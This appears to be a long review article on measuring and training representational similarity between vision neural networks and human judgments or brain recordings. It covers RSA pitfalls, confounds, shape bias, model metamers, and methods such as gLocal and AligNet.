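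An untrained network can also appear closer to the brain than a trained one because of how researchers process the data. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) reported that an untrained network matched human V1 better than a trained one, although it classified images only at chance (10% accuracy, against 75% for the trained network). Later that year, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (Leutenegger, 2026) traced this result to the choice of normalisation in the RSA calculation.

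Each voxel has its own average response, and together these averages form a pattern that is present whatever the person sees. If researchers don't subtract this pattern, it makes up a different proportion of the response to a picture that excites V1 strongly than to one that excites V1 weakly. The distances between pictures then depend largely on how strongly V1 responds to each one, which depends on contrast. The untrained network's distances also depended heavily on response strength, so its table of distances resembled V1's.

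In the recordings of natural scenes, leaving the shared pattern in put the untrained network ahead of the trained one by 0.116 in all eight people. Removing the effect of response strength put it behind by 0.009. With the dataset's standard processing, the untrained network was not ahead in any of 28 versions of the analysis. The trained network was also ahead whenever Leutenegger used an encoding score instead of RSA.

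But even the trained network's lead over the other networks meant little, because a simple program that measured only brightness and local contrast predicted V1 better than any of them. The program used at most 128 numbers per picture, while the networks used up to 2,048. The networks reached only 10–15% of a low estimate of the noise ceiling. They were small and had learned from tiny images, so larger networks might do better.

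A brain score is hard to interpret without comparing it to the score of an untrained network with the same design and that of a simple measure such as contrast. Raugel and colleagues' largest network scored 0.03 before training and 0.09 after, so only two-thirds of its final score can reflect what it learned. A high score in V1 is much weaker evidence of learning than a high score in the inferotemporal cortex, where untrained networks score lower.

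The choice of test pictures can matter as much as the baseline. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (2026) compares AlexNet with a vision transformer. On ordinary scenes, AlexNet better predicted lower visual areas and the transformer better predicted higher ones, but the variation they explained differed by at most 10 percentage points. On artificial images unlike those used to fit the linear maps, the transformer better predicted both, by up to 25 points. Two networks that seem almost equally brain-like on familiar pictures may therefore differ considerably on unfamiliar ones.

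## Does a high similarity score show that a network sees as people do?

Two systems can have a similarity score well above chance without responding to the same features or processing pictures in the same way, although researchers often take a high score to mean that they do.

### Two features that vary together

*Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes two imaginary systems. One responds only to an object's shape, and the other only to how its surface reflects light. If objects with similar shapes also tend to have similar surfaces, the two systems will produce similar tables of distances.

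In a small example with made-up ratings, the shape system represents each object by its roundness alone, and the surface system by its glossiness alone.

| Object | Roundness | Glossiness |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | 2 | 2 |
| Light bulb | 7 | 6 |
| Balloon | 9 | 9 |
| Ball of wool | 8 | 2 |
| Leather shoe | 3 | 6 |

If the test set is the fox, the cat, the light bulb and the balloon, both systems rank the six pairs in the same order from closest to farthest, and ranked RSA is a perfect 1. If the ball of wool and the leather shoe replace the cat and the light bulb, the score falls to −0.14. The shape system places the wool next to the balloon, while the surface system places it next to the fox. Neither system has changed, but the first set contained no object that was round but dull, or glossy but not round.

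Unlike the inflation that comes with wide or deep networks, this match is not due to chance, so null calibration can't reveal the problem.

Dujmović and colleagues produced the same effect in trained networks. One network learned to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories. Another learned from copies of the photographs, each with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. The researchers placed the pixels for two categories close together if the first network represented those categories as similar. The second network sorted photographs perfectly when they contained the pixel and did about as well as guessing when they didn't. Yet its RSA score with the first network on photographs with the pixel was close to the score between two networks trained on ordinary photographs, though it was low on photographs without the pixel.

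In another experiment, the researchers arranged small patches to mirror the distances between categories in recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys. A network that relied entirely on the patches matched these recordings as closely as a network trained on ImageNet and the unaltered pictures did.

Nobody arranges the pixels in real photographs to mirror a brain, so Dujmović and colleagues also tried placing the pixels without using any brain data or network. They followed only the usual hierarchy of categories, so that pixels for living things were near one another, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to pixels for bodies. The resulting network matched the human inferotemporal cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. The match was significantly worse when each category's pixel was in a random place. Any feature that differs more between broad groups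 than within them could therefore produce a high score, and photographs contain many such features, including fur, color and background.

The researchers acknowledge that they inserted every confound themselves, so their experiments don't show that confounds explain the matches in earlier studies. But a high score on one set of images can't rule out that explanation. High scores on many sets would be more convincing, but only if the sets break up the usual combinations of features, because most collections of everyday objects have the same broad division between living and artificial things.

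### A confound in natural photographs

In *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems*, Bracci, Mraz and colleagues (2023) studied a natural confound: some animals usually appear in a particular setting, such as polar bears on ice and gorillas in the jungle. The researchers used fMRI to scan 19 people as they viewed pictures of six animals on neutral backgrounds and of the animals' six typical settings. If a brain region separates animals from scenes, its response to the polar bear should be more similar to its response to the gorilla than to its response to the ice. If it represents what occurs together, the reverse should be true. The two predictions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so a region could not match one just by matching the other.

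Most higher visual areas separated animals from scenes. Only frontal and parietal regions reflected which animals and scenes go together, and the effect there was small. In four networks trained to recognize objects, the middle and later layers also separated animals from scenes, and the last stages closely matched people's judgments of which animals and scenes go together.

However, the networks' success depended on how often the animals appeared in those settings in the training images. A network trained to label whole photographs can use ice as a clue to "polar bear" without separating the bear from the ice. The human visual system apparently separates them first and relates them later. Bracci and colleagues conclude that the networks arrive at a human-like arrangement through different processing, and that the networks' representations of animals and scenes are less rich than the brain's.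 People presumably learn the pairing from experience too, so learning from co-occurrence doesn't by itself distinguish the networks from people.

### Can a fitted comparison pick out the right network?

Many studies first fit a linear map from a network's activations to human choices, then treat the network with the best predictions as the most human-like. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this reasoning on data whose source they knew:

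1. Fit a linear map from each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million odd-one-out judgments from THINGS.
2. Choose one fitted network and have it answer new triplets. Make its answers random enough to match the disagreement among people.
3. Give the simulated answers to all 20 networks, including the one that produced them, and fit each from scratch as if the answers came from people.
4. Check which network best predicts answers about images left out of the fit.

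If the method works, it should pick the network that produced the answers as the best match. Guessing would pick that network 5% of the time. The method picked it in fewer than 20% of simulations with a few thousand triplets, fewer than half with 100,000, and fewer than 80% even with 4.2 million. When the researchers added ten more networks, the figure leveled off near 70%.

The method also had trouble identifying the kind of network. With 4.2 million triplets and the larger set of networks, the winner had the right kind of training objective 73.7% of the time, although there were only three kinds. It had the right kind of architecture, convolutional or transformer, 70.3% of the time.

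The errors were systematic. A ResNet trained by OpenAI on images and captions often scored highest on answers that another network had produced. Its extra weights to fit don't fully explain this, since reducing every network to 500 dimensions did not improve the results. Networks were harder to identify when fitting had changed their distances a lot. The linear map moves every network toward the human arrangement, which removes some of the differences between networks.

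Without the linear map, the right network was easier to identify, but the networks predicted real human choices much less accurately. Avitan and Golan therefore see a trade-off between predicting people's choices accurately and telling networks apart.

An accuracy of 80% is far above chance, and confusing two similar networks may not matter much if the goal is only to show that a network contains the information needed to predict human choices. It does matter to a researcher who wants to know whether captions or category labels make a network more human-like, because the method often confuses networks trained on one with networks trained on the other. Real studies also face a harder problem than the simulation, in which one candidate was always correct, because none of their networks is a human mind.

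In a more technical defense, Yamins and Nayebi argue that if two networks perform well on a hard enough task, a good linear fit between them implies a much closer match, in which directions that correspond to individual units in one network have counterparts in the other. RSA scores can still be low, because one network may have more copies of some of these directions, which gives those directions more weight in the distances RSA compares. But their result assumes access to the activations of both systems. An odd-one-out choice shows only which of three items a person picked, so the result does little to support comparisons with human judgments. Avitan and Golan simulated only such judgments, and caution that the problem could be either more or less severe for brain recordings.

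### How things look and what they are

A single score also doesn't show which properties produce the match. In 2025, Mahner and colleagues broke the match into separate dimensions, comparing the human THINGS judgments with 20 million odd-one-out choices by VGG-16, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They used a statistical model to summarize the human choices with 68 dimensions and the network's with 70. The RSA correlation between the human and network representations was 0.55, which many researchers would count as a fair match.

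Two raters labeled each dimension as mainly visual (how things look), mainly semantic (what things are), mixed, or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or the network. They labeled five of the human dimensions and six of the network's as unclear. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, and only a few were mixed. The network had a much larger share of visual and mixed dimensions. The same visual bias appeared in four other networks, and also when a text model replaced the raters. CLIP, which was trained on captions, still had the bias, but to a lesser degree.

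The researchers then tested whether the network's dimensions matched their labels. They fitted a linear map from the network's activations to each dimension, so they could calculate the dimension's value for a new picture. They generated pictures that maximized a dimension's value, and these generally fit its label. They also edited the color, shape or background of existing pictures, and the dimensions' values mostly rose or fell as expected from their labels.

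A direct comparison with people revealed differences, even though these checks had made the dimensions look trustworthy. Correlations between the best-matched human and network dimensions reached 0.80, but the network's "animal" dimension was very low for some pictures of animals and high for some cages and pieces of mesh. A dimension for string-like things also included objects that were not string-like. Someone who looked only at the pictures with the highest values could easily have missed these differences.

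These differences help explain why people and the network sometimes made the same choice for different reasons. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much the predicted choice for each triplet changed. By this measure, people's preference for semantic dimensions was even stronger than it was by the count of dimensions.

Differences between the tasks could explain part of the contrast. People judged one photograph of each object and were told to focus on the object, while the network's choices covered 13 photographs of each. Variation among photographs of the same object may have made visual dimensions more prominent for the network. Mahner and colleagues also note that people may rely more on visual properties when they quickly recognize an object than when they judge similarity.

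Mahner and colleagues' 2026 study of 162 vision networks makes the contrast less stark. Online participants labeled 1,059 dimensions. They called 80% of the dimensions that recurred most consistently across networks semantic or both semantic and visual, and only 4% neither. They called 78% of those that recurred least neither. The dimensions that networks share are therefore fairly human-like in content, while many of those peculiar to one network mean nothing to people. But the shared dimensions were hardly more important than the others to a network's similarities, so a network can contain human-like dimensions and still give them too little weight.

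### Texture and shape

Shape and texture are a familiar example of features that vary together. In an ordinary photograph, a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat, so a network can classify it correctly using either. Geirhos and colleagues separated the two in a 2019 paper. They made pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and recorded which category people and networks chose. The standard measure is

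shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People mostly choose the shape. A standard ResNet follows the texture in 70–80% of cases, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

The preference for texture has persisted under standard training, but other training methods can reduce it. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision networks still relied mainly on texture, while networks trained with guidance from language relied much more on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reported a similar shift when training imitated the way human eyesight develops.

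However, a high shape bias does not prove that a network has human-like vision. The formula leaves out every answer that fits neither the shape nor the texture. A network that gave 20 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 70 others would have a shape bias of 67%, even though it got most of the pictures wrong. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that the supposed textures sometimes contain traces of an object's outline, so a "texture" answer may partly reflect shape.

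The background also affects scores on tests of shape processing. *Visual Anagrams* tested networks on pictures in which the conflicting texture appeared only inside the object. The object's outline was the same, so a good measure of shape processing should hardly have changed, but the scores shifted. Training on restyled photographs, a common way to reduce reliance on texture, improved networks' scores on the original test about as much as removing the background texture improved the scores of ordinary networks. Some of the trained networks' apparent improvement in shape processing may therefore come from ignoring the background.

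The test also measures which feature a network relies on when two conflict, not whether it represents the other. Mahner and colleagues found dimensions for round, boxy and tube-shaped things in VGG-16, so a network can represent simple shapes without relying on them. Networks and people still choose differently, and a similarity score from ordinary photographs could easily miss that difference.

### Images that match only for a network

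Metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart. Feather and colleagues (2023) created metamers for neural networks. They recorded a network's activations for a natural image or sound at one layer, then adjusted an artificial input until it produced nearly the same activations. If the network is insensitive to the same differences as people are, people should also recognize the artificial version.

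*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes the results of Feather and colleagues, who tested more than a dozen vision networks by asking people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. People could recognize some metamers made from early layers, but those made from deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing. The same thing happened with two hearing networks in a test of 793 words. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to inputs altered to make it fail, was the most effective remedy the researchers tried, but it did not close the gap between networks and people.

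This is a serious mismatch, because a deep layer represents a cat and a patch of apparent noise as nearly the same point, while a person sees nothing in common between them. RSA on natural photographs would never reveal it, since the test set doesn't include the noise. Such images hardly ever occur outside the laboratory, which matters if the aim is to predict how people respond to photographs, but much less if the claim is that the network has learned what people count as a cat.

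Two later studies suggest that metamers exaggerate how much networks in general differ from people. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that deep-layer metamers of a single network are unrecognizable. But metamers made for several networks at once, by switching networks every few steps, could look natural and recognizable. Much of the strangeness is therefore specific to each network, which fits the finding that the dimensions networks share are the ones people can interpret.

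*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different search, for images far from the original that still produce the same response. For the deep layers of standard networks, other networks classified these images much more accurately than they classified metamers. The usual metamers may therefore be unrepresentative of the images that produce the same response in a network. However, networks rather than people classified the images, so the result is weaker evidence of what people would recognize.

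### What is a representation about?

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even a perfect similarity score can't show what a representation is about. They draw on the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in the 1980s. Suppose dogs usually cause a certain internal state, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. The state might represent dogs, in which case responding to the horse is an error. Or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case there is no error. The correlation between the state and its causes is the same either way.

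When VGG-16's "animal" dimension is high for a cage, the network may be mistaking the cage for an animal, or the dimension may represent something other than animals. RSA and CKA compare patterns of correlation, so they can't show which explanation is correct.

One influential answer is that what a state represents depends on its function. On this view, a state represents dogs if its function is to help the system respond to dogs. Traditional versions of the theory explain an organism's functions by its evolution, which would exclude artificial networks. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning and feedback can also establish a function. A network could then have genuine representations, but researchers would have to show how its later layers use a state and how that use contributes to the network's success or failure.

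Landau and Keren think the objection undermines the strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks are coming to represent reality itself. They accept that the weaker claim, that networks learn a shared statistical model of their data, could still be true. They also suggest that the calibration results of Gröger and colleagues are an example of the disjunction problem. That seems mistaken, because calibration deals with matches that arise by chance, while the disjunction problem would remain even if two networks matched perfectly on every possible input.

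Some philosophers and scientists would reject the objection. According to holism, a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations, so two systems with the same distances between their representations represent the same things by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that even a holist should worry about how much the score changes with the test images. In the example with the fox and the balloon, a holist would have to call the two systems identical on one set of four objects and unrelated on another. A holist could answer that only the distances among all possible items count, but no experiment measures all of them.

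### What a score supports, and stronger tests

A calibrated RSA or CKA score is evidence that two systems arrange the tested items similarly, and probably other items of the same kind. A high encoding score or fitted odd-one-out accuracy is evidence that a linear map can extract the relevant information from the network. These results can help someone predict human choices or decide where in a network to look for a concept. Neither kind of result shows that the systems use the same features or steps, and neither would reveal the fractured organization that can underlie identical outputs.

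A low score can also mislead, because networks with different representations can compute the same function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that in linear networks, RSA reliably reflects the function a network computes only when a constraint allows just one table of similarities.

The most direct improvement is to choose items on which the competing explanations disagree, as Bracci and colleagues did with animals and scenes. Avitan and Golan recommend selecting triplets on which the candidate networks differ most, instead of collecting more random ones. They also suggest simulating the experiment first to check that it could identify the right network if it were among the candidates.

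Interventions provide stronger evidence about features. Removing the telltale pixel exposed the networks that relied on it. Researchers can also change a feature's activation inside a network and see whether the network's choice changes. They can't normally do this in a person, but they can edit the picture and check whether the person and the network change their answers in the same way. If a new background changes which item the network picks as the odd one out but not which one the person picks, their earlier agreement probably had different causes.

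Researchers can also fit a map from a network's representations to people's choices on one kind of image, then test it on another kind of image or a different task. If the network has learned the same features as people, the map should keep predicting their choices when shape, texture and background no longer appear in their usual combinations. If a map fitted to odd-one-out choices also predicts how people sort objects into unfamiliar categories, without further fitting, the match is less likely to depend on a quirk of the original test.

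## Can human-like structure be trained in, and what does it change?

Researchers can train a network directly on human similarity judgments instead of relying on captions or broad categories to bring it closer to people. The simplest way is to fit a linear map to people's odd-one-out choices. Studies often use such a map to test a network, but the map's output can also replace the network's original representation.

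Let xᵢ be the activation vector for picture i, and let W be a matrix of weights. The map turns each vector into Wxᵢ, and the similarity of two pictures becomes

Sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ) · (Wxⱼ)

For a triplet of pictures i, j and k, the probability that i and j are the most similar pair, which makes k the odd one out, is

p(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

Fitting adjusts W to minimize

loss = −(average log probability of the pair that people kept together) + λ × (sum of the squared weights in W)

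The second term discourages large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

Suppose one unit of a network responds to furry mammals and another to a sandy background. The fox is at (1, 0), the cat at (1, 2) and the starfish at (0, 2). The cat and the starfish have the highest dot product, 4, so the network picks the fox as the odd one out and gives the human answer, the starfish, a probability of only 5%. A linear map that doubles the first unit and divides the second by four raises that probability to 96% without adding any information about the animals. If the network had no unit for furry mammals, the cat and the starfish would be at the same point, and no linear map could separate them.

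Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted such maps in a 2022 study and tested them on objects left out of the fit, so memorizing particular pairs couldn't help. The maps also improved the match with two sets of judgments from the arrangement task, although they were fitted only to odd-one-out choices. For most networks, a linear regression explained more than 70% of the variation in the dimensions that matter most to people. Much of the information behind human judgments was evidently already in the networks, but weighted differently than in people.

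Ordinary training does little to get these weights right. Training on category labels treats all categories as equally different. Contrastive learning has a similar weakness, because once a group of pictures is far enough from the rest, its exact position hardly affects the objective.

### Changing the overall arrangement without losing the details

An unconstrained map can make a representation worse for other uses. Fitting the THINGS triplets mainly requires a map to get broad groups right, not to preserve differences between, say, two photographs of dogs. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* that an unconstrained map seemed to discard properties like pose, color and the number of objects.

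Their alternative, gLocal, adds two constraints:

loss = (1 − α) × (mismatch with human choices) + α × (change in each picture's neighbors) + λ × (distance of W from a uniform rescaling)

To measure the change in neighbors, the method converts each ImageNet photograph's similarities to all the others into shares that add up to 1, before and after applying the map. Close neighbors get the largest shares, so moving them increases the penalty the most. The last term keeps W close to a map that multiplies every unit by the same number, which would leave the arrangement unchanged.

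The table compares the two maps on a large CLIP network. In the learning test, a simple classifier learned each category from five labeled pictures. In the anomaly test, the network had to detect pictures that didn't belong to a given category. A score of 50 on that test is chance level.

| | Original | Unconstrained map | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures that keep their nearest neighbor | – | 12.2% | 76.3% |
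| Odd-one-out accuracy | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Accuracy after five examples per category | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly detection score | 90.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |

The constraints barely reduced the networks' similarity to people, so most of the damage from the unconstrained map was unnecessary. But gLocal didn't consistently help networks trained only on ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks lack some of the concepts people use, which a linear map can't add.

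### AligNet

A more ambitious approach is to change the whole network. The obvious way would be to continue its training on the THINGS judgments, but these cover only 1,854 pictures. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tried this with two networks in their 2025 study, it nearly always made them worse at learning new categories. Their method, AligNet, therefore uses the human judgments to produce a much more varied set of artificial ones:

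1. Take a network trained on images and captions, SigLIP-So400m, as the "teacher". Fit a linear map from its representation to the THINGS judgments, using a statistical model's estimate of how people would divide among the three answers instead of single choices. This raises the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%.
2. Run the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs through the teacher, and sort the resulting vectors into clusters of similar pictures. This step needs no category labels.
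3. Form 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
4. Use the teacher to calculate the probability that each pair in a triplet is the most similar.
5. Train another network, the "student", to reproduce these probabilities. A penalty keeps its weights close to their original values.

The last step is a form of distillation, which means training one network on the outputs of another. The loss for each triplet is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's three probabilities and the student's, so the student learns to be uncertain about triplets on which people would disagree.

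The researchers also distilled the teacher without first fitting it to human judgments, and separately fitted a linear map to each student. The next table gives odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS for students of the same size.

| Student's original training | Original | Unfitted teacher | Linear map only | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images with captions (SigLIP) | 43.2% | 46.4% | 61.5% | 62.5% |
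| Writing captions (CapPa) | 40.6% | 47.0% | 61.0% | 62.1% |
| Images only, large collection (DINOv2) | 51.2% | 49.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| Images only, ImageNet (DINOv1) | 46.8% | 47.9% | 56.8% | 60.6% |
| ImageNet labels (ViT-B) | 34.9% | 47.5% | 45.5% | 60.5% |

Fitting the teacher to human judgments made a large difference for every student. For the first three networks, a linear map achieved nearly as much as AligNet, which suggests that the information was already in them. For the network trained on ImageNet labels, the linear map fell far short. That network probably lacked some of the information, or had it in a form the linear map couldn't extract, and learned it from the teacher.

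### Broad categories, fine distinctions and boundaries

To test finer distinctions as well, the researchers collected a new set of judgments, called Levels, from 473 people. Levels uses three kinds of triplets of ImageNet photographs. Broad triplets show pictures from three categories, fine triplets show three pictures from one category, and boundary triplets show two from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a network's answer counted as correct if it matched the majority.

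| Triplets | Original networks | After AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 35.5–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 40.8–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 70.4–93.7% | 93.1–94.2% | 89.2% |

The improvement was largest for broad triplets. Most networks also improved on fine triplets, but DINOv1 stayed at 62.9%, which was already the best score. Improvement on fine triplets is a little surprising, since the human judgments used to train the teacher contain few fine distinctions. Some of the original networks were already very good on boundary triplets, as expected for networks trained to tell categories apart.

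The networks score above the figure for agreement among people on broad and boundary triplets. They can do this without being more human-like than people, because the human figure measures how often one person agrees with the majority of the others, and one person's choices are noisy. Suppose 70% of people would leave out the starfish from a triplet and 30% would leave out the cat. If ties are broken at random, one person will agree with the majority of four others about 61% of the time. A network that always leaves out the starfish will agree with the majority of five people about 84% of the time. A network can therefore exceed the human figure, which is not a noise ceiling, and still have room to improve.

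The study also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025 that takes in images and text. It scored 61.3% on both broad and fine triplets and 89.9% on boundary triplets. It did better than most of the original vision networks, but worse than all the AligNet networks on broad and boundary triplets.

AligNet also made the networks uncertain about the same triplets as people are. People take longer over difficult choices, with a median of 3.25 seconds for broad triplets and 2.04 seconds for boundary ones. On broad triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before AligNet and between 0.48 and 0.51 after it. The training used no response times, so this is good independent evidence that the networks match people more closely.

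### How the arrangement changes

In the original network trained on ImageNet labels, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar colors, textures or backgrounds. After training with AligNet, they were closer to other animals. In general, pictures from the same broad group moved closer together and pictures from different groups moved apart, and these changes were larger in later layers.

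The students also became more like one another, despite their different original training, because they all learned from the same teacher. Mahner and colleagues compared nine AligNet networks with their original versions and found that eight had dimensions that were more widely shared with other vision networks after AligNet training. The training also raised the average correlation between predicted and actual activity in the inferotemporal cortex from 0.352 to 0.404, although it used no brain data.

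To check that the human judgments were responsible for the new arrangement, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared an AligNet student with one that had learned from the unfitted teacher. They chose the 200 same-category pairs of photographs on which the two students disagreed most. All 49 participants gave higher average similarity ratings to the pairs that the AligNet student placed closer together. However, the instructions told participants to judge content and ignore superficial visual features, which probably favored AligNet. The other student seemed to separate pictures by properties such as color and style, which people sometimes care about too.

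### Does it help with other tasks?

A more human-like arrangement could help a network learn from few examples. A network given one picture of a lizard as an example of "animal" can recognize a dog as an animal only if it represents the two as fairly similar. In the AligNet study, a classifier trained on one labeled picture per category became more accurate in 32 of 40 combinations of network and image collection. With DINOv2, accuracy on pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its original level.

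AligNet also improved results when the test pictures differed from the training pictures. Every network improved in tests where a classifier learned a broad category such as "dog" from some breeds and had to recognize other breeds. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The gains were smaller for blurry or noisy pictures and for drawings and sculptures, where the SigLIP networks became slightly worse. For SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger network, the effect on unusual versions of ImageNet was negligible or harmful.

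Most of the improvement in learning from one example came from learning from a strong teacher. Students of the unfitted teacher also got much better at it, and fitting the teacher to human judgments added only a small, though statistically significant, improvement. The gLocal results are cleaner evidence for the effect of human judgments because that method uses no teacher. Its average gain for the large CLIP network was also modest, at 2.2 percentage points with five examples per category. When Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced the human choices with deliberately wrong ones, the map either had no effect or made the network substantially worse at other tasks.

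Human-like similarities aren't enough by themselves either. A network trained from random weights on the AligNet triplets matched the THINGS judgments almost as well as the other students. But given one example per ImageNet category, it classified images with only about 27% accuracy, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size.

Training networks on other kinds of human judgments may help with other tasks. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) cites work by Sundaram and colleagues on networks trained with DreamSim, a method based on human judgments of image similarity. These networks did better at counting objects, finding a particular object in other images and dividing an image into its parts.

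Human-like structure may also make a network easier to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found that those closer to people's broad similarity judgments were easier for people to interpret, while performance on other tasks made no clear difference. Six models is a very small sample, and the comparison doesn't test whether training a model on human judgments would make it more interpretable.

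### When similarity depends on context

AligNet and gLocal give each picture one fixed position, but human judgments of similarity change with context. *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) describes a triplet of pictures showing a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the paper's model groups the canoe with the cart, since both are vehicles, and leaves out the dog. When the triplet appeared next to a picture of a deer, a person left out the canoe, the only one of the three pictures without an animal.

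Their method calculates the similarity of pictures i and j in the context of picture c as

S(i, j | c) = xᵢ · (A_c xⱼ)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are activation vectors that have been passed through a fixed linear map and rescaled to the same length. A_c is a matrix that a small trained layer calculates from the context picture. When the deer is the context picture, A_c gives more weight to directions related to animals.

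The researchers used an earlier experiment in which people saw a picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. They combined the two chosen pictures with each of the six others to make six triplets, and treated the central picture as the context. The table shows how often the models identified the picture the person had not chosen.

| Network | No fitting | Fixed map | Map that depends on context |
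|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, after AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP, original | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, after AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT, original | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, after AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Letting the map depend on context raised every network's score by 7 to 10 percentage points. AligNet then made almost no difference for SigLIP, but it still made a large difference for the ViT, which had learned from category labels.

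Some of this gain may come from how the researchers built the triplets. Participants had judged which pictures resembled the central one, not which of three was the odd one out. So the model could do well by finding the picture least like the context, without learning how context changes the similarity between the other two. Born and colleagues acknowledge that two pictures similar to the central one need not be similar to each other. A better test would have people judge the same triplet in several contexts.

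### Learning from brain recordings

Brain activity can replace similarity judgments as the source of human structure. In *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) used fMRI recordings from the higher visual areas of three people, who each saw 1,200 training pictures from 150 categories. Training alternated between matching pictures with recordings and adjusting the network so that its distances between pictures became more like the distances between the matched recordings.

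The new arrangement extended to 50 categories left out of the training. Agreement with the THINGS odd-one-out choices rose from 43.7% to 49.9%, averaged over networks trained on each of the three people's recordings. The networks also got better at learning broad categories from one example. The odd-one-out improvement is much smaller than AligNet's, which isn't surprising, since AligNet was trained on the same kind of judgment that the test uses. Recordings from three people are also noisier and cover fewer objects than millions of choices.

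It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the brain data. The method used category labels to decide whether a picture and a recording belonged together, so the network could also have learned from the labels. The recordings also differ from person to person, and Chen and colleagues call the method's reliance on individual data a major limitation.

### Whose judgments, and for which tasks?

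Human judgments are expensive to collect, and training on them requires deciding whose to use. AligNet's 10 million artificial triplets reflect the average similarity judgments of the THINGS participants, along with any mistakes the teacher model makes in predicting human judgments. The Levels participants were all 18 to 50 years old, fluent in English and recruited online, so their judgments can't reveal every bias. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human representations may vary across cultures.

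Matching human similarity judgments may also be the wrong goal for some tasks. People usually group photographs by what they show, but a program that detects faulty fabric has to distinguish small differences in texture. gLocal made two CLIP networks trained on large web collections slightly less accurate at classifying textures from five examples. Muttenthaler and colleagues also point out that human judgments contain errors and contradictions that might be better left out of a technical system.

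A network may not need direct training on human judgments to match people closely on broad groups, as Mehta and Bonner showed with their eight-class labels. Human judgments seem most useful when a network already has the right information but needs to weight it differently, or when it has to match people's uncertainty as well as their choices.

These methods also differ in how much of the network they change. A linear map on the final representation leaves every earlier step unchanged. A network that recognized a fox partly by its background still does, even if the map gives the background less weight. AligNet changes weights throughout the network, so it can change how the network processes a picture. But its loss depends only on the final similarities, so the network doesn't have to reach them as people do. Tests with edited backgrounds and textures could show whether it does.
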